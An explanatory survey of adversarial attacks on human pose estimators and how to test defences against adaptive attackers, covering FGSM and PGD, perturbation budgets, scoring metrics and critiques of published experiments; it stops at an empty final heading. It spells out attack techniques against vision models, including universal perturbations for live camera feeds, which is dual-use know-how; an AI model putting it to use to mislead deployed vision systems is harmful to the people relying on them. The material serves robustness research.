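# Defending human pose estimators against imperceptible adversarial attacks, and testing the defences against adaptive attackers

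## How pose estimators work and how small perturbations mislead them

A human pose estimator is a neural network that locates a person's joints in an image or video. It returns the positions of a fixed list of keypoints, such as wrists, hips and ankles. *Vision-based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists human-computer interaction, gaming, sport analysis and motion capture among the uses of pose estimation. *The Devil is in the Details* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) adds health care and video surveillance, and *RePose* (2026) applies pose estimates to rehabilitation exercises.

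Like other neural networks, pose estimators can be misled by small changes to their input. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels, in a pattern computed for the purpose, can move the predicted joints a long way while the picture still looks the same to most people. The errors then affect any software that uses the pose. Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, attacked sports videos and passed the resulting poses to a program that names the action. Its accuracy fell from 79.03% to 72.85% with the least affected of four pose estimators and from 71.73% to 57.87% with the most affected. With the most affected estimator, random noise of matched size caused nearly half as large a drop, to 65.33%. The action recogniser had not been trained on these videos, so the figures describe only one off-the-shelf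 pipeline.

### One image through a heatmap estimator

*Simple Baselines for Human Pose Estimation and Tracking* (Xiao, Wu and Wei, 2018) presents an estimator designed to be as simple as possible while still working well, so it is a good example to follow step by step.

Given a photograph of one person, a separate network called the person detector draws a box around her. The software extends the box to a height-to-width ratio of 4:3, cuts it out and resizes the crop to 256 by 192 pixels. A ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, reduces the crop to an 8-by-6 grid of features. Three more layers each double the resolution, and a last layer outputs one heatmap per keypoint, a 64-by-48 grid of scores. COCO, the public dataset used in most of this work, labels 17 keypoints per person, so the network outputs 17 heatmaps.

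During training the network learns to match an ideal heatmap for each keypoint, a smooth bump centred on the position that a human annotator marked. At cell p the ideal score is

exp(−‖p − p\*‖² / 2σ²)

where p\* is the true position and σ sets the width of the bump. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep High-Resolution Representation Learning for Human Pose Estimation*, the paper that introduced the widely used HRNet, set σ to one heatmap pixel, so the score drops close to zero within three cells. The training loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the mean squared difference between predicted and ideal heatmaps.

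To get coordinates, the software finds the cell with the highest value in each heatmap and shifts the estimate a quarter of a cell towards the cell with the second-highest value. Each cell covers a square of four by four pixels in the crop, so the shift is one pixel. The software then maps the point back to the original photograph.

Because the estimator picks the highest cell, a perturbation can mislead it by raising a second bump elsewhere in the heatmap, without moving the original one. Once the second bump is slightly taller, the predicted wrist jumps there. When Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) steered estimators towards a chosen false pose in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, many of the heatmaps had two bumps, one at the true joint and one at the false one.

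Most published systems add one more step, which *Self Adversarial Training for Human Pose Estimation* (2017) describes as a way to stabilise predictions. They run the network again on the mirror image of the crop, mirror the heatmaps back, swap left and right joints, and average the two sets before finding the peak. Huang and colleagues found that the two sets do not line up in the commonly used code, and that several well-known systems shift the mirrored result by a pixel without explaining why. Correcting this misalignment, together with an error in how heatmaps encode positions, raised one HRNet model from 73.5 to 75.2 on COCO's 100-point average-precision scale.

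When a defence is tested, the mirror step is part of the system under attack. A perturbation computed only for the unmirrored image accounts for only half of what the software averages. Shah and colleagues switched mirroring off in their experiments. This keeps the comparison between networks clean, but their results are for a slightly different system from the one many people run.

The older alternative to heatmaps is direct coordinate regression, in which the final layers output x and y for each joint without producing a grid. DeepPose, which brought deep networks to pose estimation in 2014, worked this way. Heatmaps have generally been more accurate since, as *RSPose* (2025) notes, and in tests by Shah and colleagues they also kept more of their score under attack. They offer two guesses about the reason. First, a heatmap's peak always lies inside the image, while a regressed coordinate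 can land anywhere. Second, the regression loss is close to what the benchmark measures, so raising it directly harms the score, whereas an attack that worsens a heatmap may leave its peak in the right place. If the second guess is right, the apparent robustness of heatmaps comes partly from the attacker's choice of loss, and a better loss could remove that advantage.

### More than one person

The estimator above is a top-down system, which finds each person first and then looks for joints inside each box. Resizing every person to the same crop size makes the network less sensitive to how large people appear, and *LGM-Pose* (2025) gives this as a reason for the design's higher accuracy. But the pose network runs once per person, and *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026) points out that computation therefore grows linearly with the number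 of people.

Bottom-up systems first locate every joint in the image, using one pass to produce a single heatmap per joint type. The left-elbow heatmap, for example, has a peak at every left elbow in the scene. A grouping step then assigns each joint to a person. OpenPose groups joints using a predicted field of limb directions, while HigherHRNet gives each joint a numerical tag and groups joints whose tags are close. Bottom-up methods are faster than top-down ones but have trouble with crowds and with people at very different scales. In the 2019 comparison by Sun and colleagues, the best bottom-up system scored 69.6 on COCO, and their own top-down network scored 75.5. Newer single-stage models, such as YOLO-Pose, predict people and their keypoints together in one pass.

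Top-down and bottom-up systems also have different weaknesses. In a top-down system, an attacker can make the detector miss the person without attacking the pose network. In a bottom-up system, the number of heatmap peaks has no natural limit, so an attacker can make the system detect many people who are not there.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a model fail. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the loss L small. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image x to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a maximisation under a constraint:

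maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

δ is the perturbation, y is the correct answer, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets each red, green or blue value change by at most 8. Mądry and colleagues wrote about image classifiers, where y is a class label. For a heatmap estimator, y is the set of ideal heatmaps, and L can be the squared error that the network trained on.

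The quickest approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes this gradient. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

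Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum to explain why such tiny changes matter. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n pixel values with weights of average size m. If every value changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by εmn. For a 256 by 192 colour crop, which has 147,456 values, that is 147,456 times εm. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If the weights are equal in size, it typically changes the sum by about the square root of n, or 384, times εm. A perturbation computed this way is therefore several hundred times more effective than noise that looks just as faint. This argument applies to a deep network only as far as the network behaves like a weighted sum near the starting image.

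That limit is the reason for taking many small steps, with a fresh gradient at each. Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Clip returns every value to within ε of the original image (and to the valid range of 0 to 255). Take a pixel value of 120 with ε = 8 and α = 3. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 123, then 126, then 129, which Clip cuts back to 128. Later steps can still bring it down again if the gradient changes sign. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful tester repeats it from several. The version that starts from the unaltered image goes by the names IGSM and BIM. With a budget of 8 and a hundred such steps, Shah and colleagues drove every pose estimator they tried below 5% of its original score.

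Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several small images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and a pose estimator's loss, a squared error over 17 heatmaps, could behave differently.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

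The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong answer, replaces y with it, and changes the plus sign before the step to a minus, so that the step reduces the loss for that answer. For a classifier, the natural target is the least likely class. Poses have no equivalent, so Shah and colleagues drew target poses at random from those in the dataset that have no joint correctly placed relative to the true pose.

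Both kinds normally need a new calculation for every image, but a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on most images. The attacker builds it by running through a training set, adding a small multiple of the gradient's sign for each batch and keeping the total within the budget. Attacking an image then takes a single addition, which makes a universal perturbation a more practical threat to a live camera feed than an attack that needs a hundred gradient steps per frame.

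Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, except for the outcome of any random draws it makes while running. A black-box attacker lacks this access, and can either compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one, or query the real model and watch its output. Mroczek and Kepski queried the model up to 902 times per frame, trying batches of random changes and keeping whichever moved the predicted pose furthest from the prediction on the clean frame. They needed neither gradients nor the true joint positions.

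Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial product. White-box attacks are still the right test for a defence, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and the weights may not stay secret.

### Defences, and attackers who know about them

Many proposed defences belong to one of three families. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked versions of its training images, which are generated anew as it learns. Input transformation alters each image before it reaches the network, for instance by smoothing it, to try to disrupt the perturbation. Detection leaves the predictions unchanged and tries to flag attacked images so that other software can reject them. Other approaches include networks with redesigned internal units and defences with a mathematical proof of security.

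Suppose an engineer defends a pose estimator by blurring its input images. She tests the blur on a thousand attacked images that she made last month against the undefended estimator, and most joints return to their places. This shows only that blurring removes most of the effect of perturbations computed without it. An attacker who knows about the blur computes the gradient through the blur and the network together and looks for a perturbation that still works after blurring. To judge the defence, the engineer needs to test whether such perturbations exist, which she has not done.

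An adaptive attack is designed against a specific defence, with full knowledge of how it works, and targets the whole defended system. Defences have a poor record against such attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all for image classifiers and all claiming white-box robustness, and broke six completely and one partially. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen more, none of them for pose estimation, and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one. Almost all the papers proposing these thirteen defences already included an attack described as adaptive, but it was often one that had broken an earlier defence and had not been reworked for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defence.

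Many of these failures come from gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this geometrically, as the local gradient no longer pointing usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the defence appears perfect. But an attacker who finds another way to choose the pixels can, with a budget of 8, push almost any of them over its nearest rounding boundary. The network then receives a change of 16 in that pixel, twice the attacker's budget.

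## Setting the attacker's limits and choosing the score

The rounding defence fails against an attacker with a budget of 8, but with a budget of 2 the attacker can push only about a quarter of the pixel values over a rounding boundary, so the same defence looks far better. A tester must therefore set the attacker's limits before running any tests and use the same limits for every defence being compared. Security researchers call the full set of limits a threat model, which covers what the attacker knows and wants, how much she may change the image, and how often she may run the model.

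The attacker may know about more than the network's weights. A top-down system also has a person detector, a cropping and resizing step, and often a second pass on the mirrored image. The tester should say which of these the attacker knows about and can compute gradients through. The attacker's goal might be to cause any wrong pose, produce one chosen pose, misplace a single wrist, or prevent the system from detecting anyone.

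The number of runs matters most for black-box attackers. Mroczek and Kepski allowed their attacker 15 rounds of 30 candidates, with two queries per candidate and two more per frame, for a total of 902 queries per frame. A white-box attacker also has a limit on gradient steps and random restarts, but it mostly reflects how long the tester is willing to wait, so it should be generous.

The budget also needs a unit and a statement of where the perturbation is added. A perturbation has to survive cropping and resizing if it is added to the original photograph, but not if it is added to the crop. Shah and colleagues tested budgets from 0.25 to 32 levels. A change of 0.25 disappears when the image is saved in whole-number levels, so an attack of that size assumes the attacker can feed unrounded values directly into the network.

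### Three kinds of budget

The budgets so far have all been per-pixel ones. Two alternatives are common. A Euclidean budget caps the overall length of the perturbation, and a sparse budget caps the number of pixels that change:

Euclidean: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ρ

sparse: at most k pixels have a nonzero change

The 256 by 192 crop has 147,456 values, so changing every value by 8 levels gives a Euclidean length of 8 × √147,456 = 3,072. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 3,072 could instead turn 50 pixels from almost black to almost white. The same budget therefore allows either faint grain over the whole picture or fifty bright specks. A sparse budget limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so it usually comes with a per-pixel cap as well.

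*Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a white-box attack on COCO images of 512 by 512 pixels. The attack alternates between PGD steps, which set how much the pixels change, and a ranking, which limits the changes to the top 10,000 pixels, about 4% of the image. The ranking can favour pixels with a large loss gradient or pixels in busy regions, where changes are harder to see. The main results use the gradient alone.

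On HigherHRNet, the local attack lowered average precision from 0.671 to 0.605, while PGD on all pixels lowered it to 0.463. But the local attack had a cap of 160 levels and PGD a cap of 16. The local attack leaves 96% of the picture unchanged and changes the rest quite strongly, by roughly 36 levels on a typical colour channel. This estimate is derived from the published image-quality figures and assumes that the selected pixels account for all of the difference between the images. Choosing pixels only by how busy their surroundings are made the changes slightly harder to see on the same measures, but weakened the attack, which then lowered average precision only to 0.642. Jiang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial learning for coordinate regression through k-layer penetrating representation*, also change very few pixels, chosen by how strongly each one is linked to features inside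 the network.

Stated caps are worth checking against the finished images. Liu and colleagues perturbed whole images for two estimators, but only the crops around people for a third, ViTPose. For PGD, the image-quality figures imply a typical change of about 16 levels on the whole images, which agrees with the cap. On the ViTPose crops they imply about 37 levels, which exceeds the cap, so some other step, perhaps resizing, must have altered those crops too. Reporting the largest pixel difference between the original and attacked images would show whether the cap was met.

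Some attacks do not fit any of these budgets. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, some of them by a lot, without anyone noticing. *DualFlow*, a paper from outside pose estimation, describes several attacks that displace pixels slightly instead of adding noise under a cap. Testing a defence only under a per-pixel budget does not show whether it stops these attacks.

### Testing the word "imperceptible"

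Liu and colleagues call their attack imperceptible because it scores well on three computed measures. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the average squared pixel difference, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two images. They acknowledge that such measures do not fully capture what people see, and they did not test the attack's imperceptibility with human viewers.

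Shah and colleagues showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the attacked version on the right. They asked for a rating of 1 (no visible difference), 2 (visible but not annoying) or 3 (visible and annoying). They then fitted a normal curve to the ratings at each budget and used the curve to estimate the chance of a visible difference.

| ε | Mean rating | Published chance of being noticed | Share of ratings that noticed, worked out from the mean |
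|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1% | 7–14% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1% | 8–15% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17% | 22–44% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 48% | 48–96% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 78% | 77–100% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 98% | 93–100% |

The published percentages are almost certainly too low at small budgets. They match the area under the fitted curve above 2, but a rating of exactly 2 already means that the person saw a difference. The last column uses the mean rating instead of the curve. If a share q of the ratings were 2 or 3 and the rest were 1, the mean is between 1 + q and 1 + 2q, so q is between (mean − 1)/2 and mean − 1. At ε = 2, this means that at least 7.5% of ratings were 2 or 3, compared with the published figure of about 1%. At ε = 8, the published 48% is the lowest value consistent with the mean.

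Some viewers who reported a difference may have been guessing. The mean ratings at ε = 1 and ε = 2 are nearly equal, which would make sense if a few people claim to see a difference whatever they are shown, but the study included no pairs of identical images to measure this. It also gave viewers the original for comparison, which someone watching a camera feed does not have. Even so, "imperceptible" is a fair description of ε = 2 for most viewers but a poor one of ε = 8, which Shah and colleagues describe as popular and use for their longest attacks. The black-box attack by Mroczek and Kepski has a cap of 10. A tester can avoid arguing over the word by reporting the score at several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, so that readers can choose the budget that suits their use.

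Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LatentStealth*, try to hide the perturbation differently. They attack body pose and shape models, which fit a three-dimensional surface to the person in a photograph. A network called an autoencoder compresses the photograph into a code, and the attack adds slight random noise to the code before the network rebuilds the image. The difference between the rebuilt image and the photograph is the starting perturbation. Three gradient steps on the pixels then increase the model's error, while a penalty keeps the change small. Noise added to the code is meant to follow the structure of the picture, so that it stands out less than noise added to the pixels.

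The largest change that the final perturbations make in an image averages about 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 2.5 levels out of 255. These perturbations raised the average error of the fitted surface from 41 to 89 millimetres on the largest version of the SMPLer-X model. PGD raised it only to 60 millimetres, with changes ten times as large.

That comparison is better evidence about the PGD runs than about the autoencoder. A budget of 25 levels includes every perturbation of 2.5 levels, so a well-tuned PGD attack with the same loss should do at least as well. On another model, Hand4Whole, PGD changed the errors by less than 0.1%, while LatentStealth raised the surface error by 37%. Because the much fainter attack succeeded, PGD's small effect is probably due to an ineffective attack rather than a robust model.

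The paper's threat model also does not match its algorithm. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the model's outputs and makes three queries, but each step of their attack uses the gradient of a loss computed from those outputs. Computing that gradient requires backpropagating through the target model, which requires its weights, so the method is best read as a white-box attack with three gradient steps. Like Liu and colleagues, they judged visibility with computed measures and not with viewers, although a typical change of about one level is probably hard to see.

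### PCKh, OKS and average precision

The score decides which errors count as damage. PCKh, the usual choice on the MPII dataset of single people, is the simplest:

PCKh = (visible keypoints with dᵢ ≤ 0.5h) / (all visible keypoints)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and the true position of keypoint i, and h is the size of the person's head. With a head of 40 pixels, a wrist 19 pixels off counts as correct, while one 21 pixels off counts as wrong, the same as one on the far side of the picture. An attack could therefore shift every predicted joint from 2 pixels off to 19 without lowering the estimator's score.

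Object Keypoint Similarity replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve:

OKS = Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / (2s²κᵢ²)) / (number of labelled keypoints)

The sum runs over the keypoints the annotators labelled. The scale s is the square root of the person's area in pixels, and κᵢ sets the error tolerance for each type of joint. *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation* (Ronchi and Perona, 2017) reports that these tolerances come from 5,000 images that several people annotated independently, so joints on which people disagree more have larger tolerances.

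For the wrist, the COCO constant is σ = 0.062, as listed in the code page *Calculate OKS(Object Keypoints Similarity) from two sets of keypoints*. COCO's own evaluation sets κ = 2σ, which gives 0.124. For a person of scale 150 pixels, sκ is 18.6 pixels, and the wrist scores are:

10 pixels off: exp(−100 / 691.9) ≈ 0.87

40 pixels off: exp(−1600 / 691.9) ≈ 0.10

The doubling is easy to miss. The documentation of *scirs2-metrics 0.4.4*, a software library, gives the same formula with σ in place of κ, which changes the score for the 10-pixel error to 0.56. Two groups could run the same attack on the same model and publish very different scores, so a report should name its evaluation code.

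The tolerances also make some attacks look milder than others. On the same person, a 10-pixel error scores about 0.41 for an eye and 0.95 for a hip. Because OKS is an average, it can also hide a large error in the one joint that matters. If one wrist moves 40 pixels and the other 16 keypoints stay correct, the person still scores 0.95, even though this would be a complete failure for software that reads hand gestures.

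Images with several people need a further step, because the software may miss someone or invent someone. COCO's average precision deals with this as follows. Within each image, the evaluation code takes the predicted people in order of the estimator's confidence and matches each to the annotated person with the highest OKS, removing that person from the pool. A match counts as correct if its OKS exceeds a threshold t. The code then ranks the predictions from all images by confidence and works down the list, recording precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of annotated people found so far). The final score is

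AP = average of pₜ(r) over t = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95 and r = 0, 0.01, …, 1

where pₜ(r) is the precision at recall r under threshold t.

The person with the displaced wrist has an OKS of 0.947, which passes nine of the ten thresholds, so the attack barely lowers AP. AP also depends on how the estimator ranks its predictions by confidence. When Ronchi and Perona gave two leading systems ideal confidence scores and left every keypoint in place, AP rose by about 5%. An attack can therefore lower AP by scrambling the ranking, without moving any joints. However, invented people do not lower AP if the estimator ranks them below every correct prediction.

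Ronchi and Perona also sort keypoint errors by kind, which AP does not do. They measure how close a prediction is by the joint's own term in the OKS sum. They call a prediction good above 0.85, since human annotators differ by about as much, and call it jitter between 0.5 and 0.85. Below 0.5 it may be an inversion, where the prediction lands on the wrong side of the same body (a left knee on the right knee), a swap, where it lands on someone else, or a miss, where it lands near no joint at all. For the wrist in the example, jitter covers errors from about 11 to 22 pixels. The two systems they compared had almost equal AP, 0.608 and 0.598, but one made twice as many swaps as the other. Two attacked estimators could differ in the same way, and for a sports program that tracks several players, the swaps would be far more harmful.

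### Reading a score under attack

Estimators start from different clean scores, so Shah and colleagues report how much of the score survives:

relative score = 100 × (score under attack) / (score on clean images)

The relative score, PCKh under attack divided by clean PCKh, is useful for comparing how badly an attack damages different networks, but on its own it can favour a less accurate estimator. Suppose one defence lowers the clean PCKh to 50 and keeps 40 under attack, for a relative score of 80%. Another leaves the clean PCKh at 80 and keeps 48 under attack, for a relative score of 60%. The second defence is better despite its lower relative score, because it is more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

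The figures from Li and colleagues have the same problem. Their attack raised the surface error (lower is better) of SMPLer-X from 41 to 89 millimetres and that of another model, OSX, from 86 to 134, adding about 48 millimetres to each. Expressed as percentages, the increases are 115% for SMPLer-X and 56% for OSX, which makes OSX look twice as robust even though its error was higher both before and after the attack. Papers should always report clean and attacked scores next to the ratio.

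An evaluation should report a score for each joint as well as the overall average. Under one white-box attack by Shah and colleagues, necks kept about 35% of their clean score and hips about 3%, averaged over six networks. A defence could raise the overall average by protecting heads and necks while leaving the legs as exposed as before, which would not help a program that checks someone's squat.

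Targeted attacks need a separate score because the attacker wants the model to predict a particular pose. Shah and colleagues compute PCKh against the target pose, so a high value means that the attack succeeded. An evaluation should also report the ordinary score against the true pose, because an attack that moves a wrist halfway to its target can fail on the target score and still leave the wrist badly wrong.

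All these scores compare the prediction with a reference, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. The reference can be the ground truth, meaning the positions that human annotators marked, or the estimator's own prediction on the clean image. Mroczek and Kepski used the clean prediction as the reference in their search. Their reported scores must use annotations, however, because the mean OKS for one estimator on unattacked frames is 0.74, and comparing a prediction with itself would give 1.

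Distance from the clean prediction measures how much an attack changes the output, but the change doesn't always make the output less accurate. If the clean prediction was wrong, an attack may move a joint closer to its true position. Li and colleagues saw this with OSX, where PGD reduced one measure of face error from 3.5 to 3.0 millimetres. A score based on distance from the clean prediction would have counted this improvement as damage.

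The clean prediction is an even worse reference for judging a defence. An estimator that returned the same standing figure for every photograph would match its clean predictions under any attack, and so appear completely robust. Scoring it against the annotations would show that it is inaccurate even on unattacked photographs.

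## Building an attack strong enough for a pose model

A score under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack within the same budget may push it lower. A tester therefore needs an attack that reliably breaks the undefended estimator before she can learn anything from attacking a defended one. Image classification offers ready-made attacks and settings, but Liu and colleagues caution that adapting them to joint positions is not straightforward. An attack on a classifier only has to make one wrong label outscore the right one, whereas bringing PCKh to zero requires a single perturbation that moves the predicted position of every visible joint by more than half a head size.

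### One step, ten steps and a hundred steps

Shah and colleagues attacked six networks on MPII, which has about 25,000 training images and 3,000 validation images. DeepPose regresses coordinates, and the other five produce heatmaps. Chained Predictions locates the joints in sequence, using those already found to help find the next. The stacked hourglass passes the image through several similar stages, called stacks. Each stack shrinks its features, enlarges them again and outputs a set of heatmaps for the next stack to refine. They tested two-stack and eight-stack versions. The last two networks build on the hourglass. Attention Hourglass adds a mechanism that weights regions of the image. DLCM (the Deeply Learned Compositional Model) has five stacks, and the middle three predict bones and larger body parts instead of joints.

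Each attack started from the unaltered image and, for the heatmap networks, used the squared error of the last set of heatmaps as its loss. The table gives the results for a budget of 8. The relative scores come from untargeted attacks, and target PCKh is PCKh measured against the attacker's chosen pose.

| Network | Clean PCKh | Relative score, 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Target PCKh, 20 steps | 100 steps |
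|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourglass, 8 stacks | 88.5 | 75.5 | 20.4 | 3.5 | 60.5 | 94.1 |
| DLCM | 89.5 | 76.1 | 17.7 | 1.8 | 52.9 | 91.4 |
| Attention Hourglass | 87.9 | 76.8 | 16.1 | 2.1 | 55.5 | 86.8 |
| Hourglass, 2 stacks | 87.6 | 69.5 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 66.3 | 83.0 |
| Chained Predictions | 81.8 | 57.7 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 72.6 | 97.8 |
| DeepPose | 57.0 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 79.7 | 99.0 |

Shah and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from classification that sets the number of attack steps at the smaller of 1.25ε (rounded up) and ε + 4. For a budget of 8 that gives ten steps, supposedly enough to break a classifier completely. But the undefended eight-stack hourglass keeps a fifth of its score after ten steps and only 3.5% after a hundred, so a tester who followed the rule would credit it with robustness it does not have. Shah and colleagues write that every network lost more than 95% of its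 score after a hundred steps. Their table shows this for five of the six networks, but the two-stack hourglass kept 7.1%.

Raising FGSM's one-step budget from 2 to 8 levels lowers the relative score of the eight-stack network only from 79% to 75%, while ten steps with a budget of half a level lower it to 71%. FGSM therefore missed perturbations within its larger budget that were far more harmful, and the same holds for DLCM and Attention Hourglass. A single step of 8 levels goes well beyond the range where the starting gradient is reliable.

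Shah and colleagues found that untargeted attacks worked best with step sizes between ε/3 and ε/2, and targeted attacks with step sizes between ε/9 and ε/7. With steps of ε/3, a pixel value needs six steps to cross the permitted range from −ε to +ε, so a ten-step attack can make little more than one full crossing. With steps of ε/8, one crossing takes sixteen of the steps in a twenty-step attack. A short attack therefore has to use either coarse steps or steps too small to move pixel values far enough. A hundred-step attack can avoid both problems by starting with large steps and finishing with small ones.

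### Rankings that change with the attack

Shah and colleagues say that the networks rank in more or less the same order of robustness across attacks. They conclude that eight stacks are more robust than two, and that DLCM resists attack better than the other hourglass networks, perhaps because it models the structure of the skeleton. Their hundred-step results contradict both conclusions. After 100 steps, DLCM has the lowest relative score of the four hourglass networks and the two-stack network has the highest, twice that of the eight-stack network. In targeted attacks, the two-stack network is the easiest of the four to steer towards a false pose after 20 steps but the hardest after 100.

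The case for DLCM is weak even at ten steps, where the eight-stack hourglass kept more of its score than DLCM did. DLCM leads under the 20-step targeted attack but loses that lead by 100 steps. Depth and body structure may only slow the attack down. Most white-box attackers can easily run a hundred gradient steps per image, so slowing them by that much is a weak defence.

The two-stack network's 7.1% could reflect real resistance or an attack that had still not finished. The next experiment suggests the attack was unfinished, so it would also be a mistake to call the two-stack network the most robust.

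### Attacking every stack

The main experiments attack only the heatmaps from the last stack. But training grades each stack's heatmaps, and each stack builds on those before it. An attacker can use all of them by adding up the losses:

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K

where L_k is the squared error of the heatmaps from stack k. With a budget of 8 and 20 targeted steps, attacking every stack raised the target PCKh of the eight-stack network from 60.5 to 73.0, or 72.7 in the detailed table. For the two-stack network it rose from 66.3 to 80.5. Untargeted attacks improved too. After ten steps the relative score fell from 20.4% to 15.2% with eight stacks and from 15.1% to 10.7% with two.

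Shah and colleagues offer two reasons. An error in an early stack feeds into every later stack, and the extra losses give the gradient a shorter route back to the image. The second reason would also explain why the eight-stack network looked more robust than the two-stack one, since its last output is further from the pixels.

For the two-stack network, attacking both stacks for 20 steps achieved nearly as much as attacking only the last one for 100 (80.5 versus 83.0). The supplementary tables have no 100-step results for attacks on every stack, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining 7.1% would survive 100 steps. The choice of which outputs to attack is enough to move this network from one end of the ranking to the other. Under the 20-step targeted attack on both stacks, it kept 5.7% of its ordinary score, less than Chained Predictions (9.7%) or DeepPose (6.8%), the two networks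 that look weakest in the table.

An evaluation should therefore attack every output that was supervised during training, even if the deployed software uses only the last one. Including the intermediate heatmaps in the attack loss takes almost no extra compute, because the network produces them anyway.

### Heatmaps against coordinates

DeepPose and the hourglass networks differ in much more than their output format, so Shah and colleagues also trained heatmap networks on a ResNet like the one in their DeepPose. Under a ten-step attack with a budget of 8, DeepPose kept 6.0% of its score. The matched heatmap network kept 17.3% when pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 14.2% without pretraining. They conclude that heatmaps are more robust and that pretraining helps.

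Both findings come from ten-step attacks. The tables contain no hundred-step results for the matched networks, and among the networks that have them, the gap between DeepPose and Chained Predictions shrinks, with the two at 0.2% and 0.5%. The benefit of pretraining also depends on the perturbation budget. At ε = 1 the pretrained network kept 67.5% and the other 68.1%, so pretraining made no apparent difference for perturbations that most people cannot see.

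The COCO experiments complicate the comparison further. Shah and colleagues ran three networks, DeepPose, Chained Predictions and the two-stack hourglass, and scored them by counting correct keypoints. At a budget of 8, the networks ranked as they had on MPII, with DeepPose keeping 3.3% after ten steps and the hourglass 15.2%. But at a budget of 0.25, DeepPose kept 91% and the two heatmap networks 81% and 82%, and DeepPose still led slightly at a budget of 1. When targeted attacks were run on MPII, 80% of DeepPose's joints reached the false pose after 20 steps at a budget of 8, more than for any heatmap network attacked through its last output alone. But on COCO only 21% did, compared with 74% for the hourglass.

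Shah and colleagues also argue for moving away from regression in three-dimensional pose estimation. They attacked one published 3D model through its depth coordinate, which the model regresses directly, and its mean joint error rose from 60 to 360 millimetres. However, they tested no heatmap-based 3D model for comparison. The evidence that heatmaps protect an estimator is weak. Heatmaps withstand a short squared-error attack on MPII better than regressed coordinates do, but most of the advantage disappears when the attacker takes more steps.

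### Which joints move first

Under an untargeted iterative attack, the eight-stack hourglass kept 46% of its score for necks, 35% for heads, 21% for wrists, 11% for knees, 9% for ankles and 3% for hips. Necks were the most robust joint in every heatmap network tested on MPII, and leg joints were again among the most vulnerable on COCO. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because heads appear in roughly the same part of most training crops, while limbs can appear almost anywhere, so it is harder to make the network place a head somewhere unusual.

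Targeted attacks rank the joints differently. Averaged over the six networks, 82% of hips reached their false position, compared with 69% of necks, 52% of heads and 51% of wrists. Wrists are therefore fairly easy to displace but hard to move to a chosen position. The crop explanation only partly fits this result, since wrists vary in position more than any other joint and should be easy to move to a new one. The wrist's false position may often be further away, but we cannot tell from the published averages.

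The short attack may also partly explain these gaps. The other results suggest that a hundred steps would drive the scores for most joints close to zero, leaving much less difference between them. Per-joint scores for a defence should therefore come from an attack that has run until it converges.

### Universal and transferred perturbations

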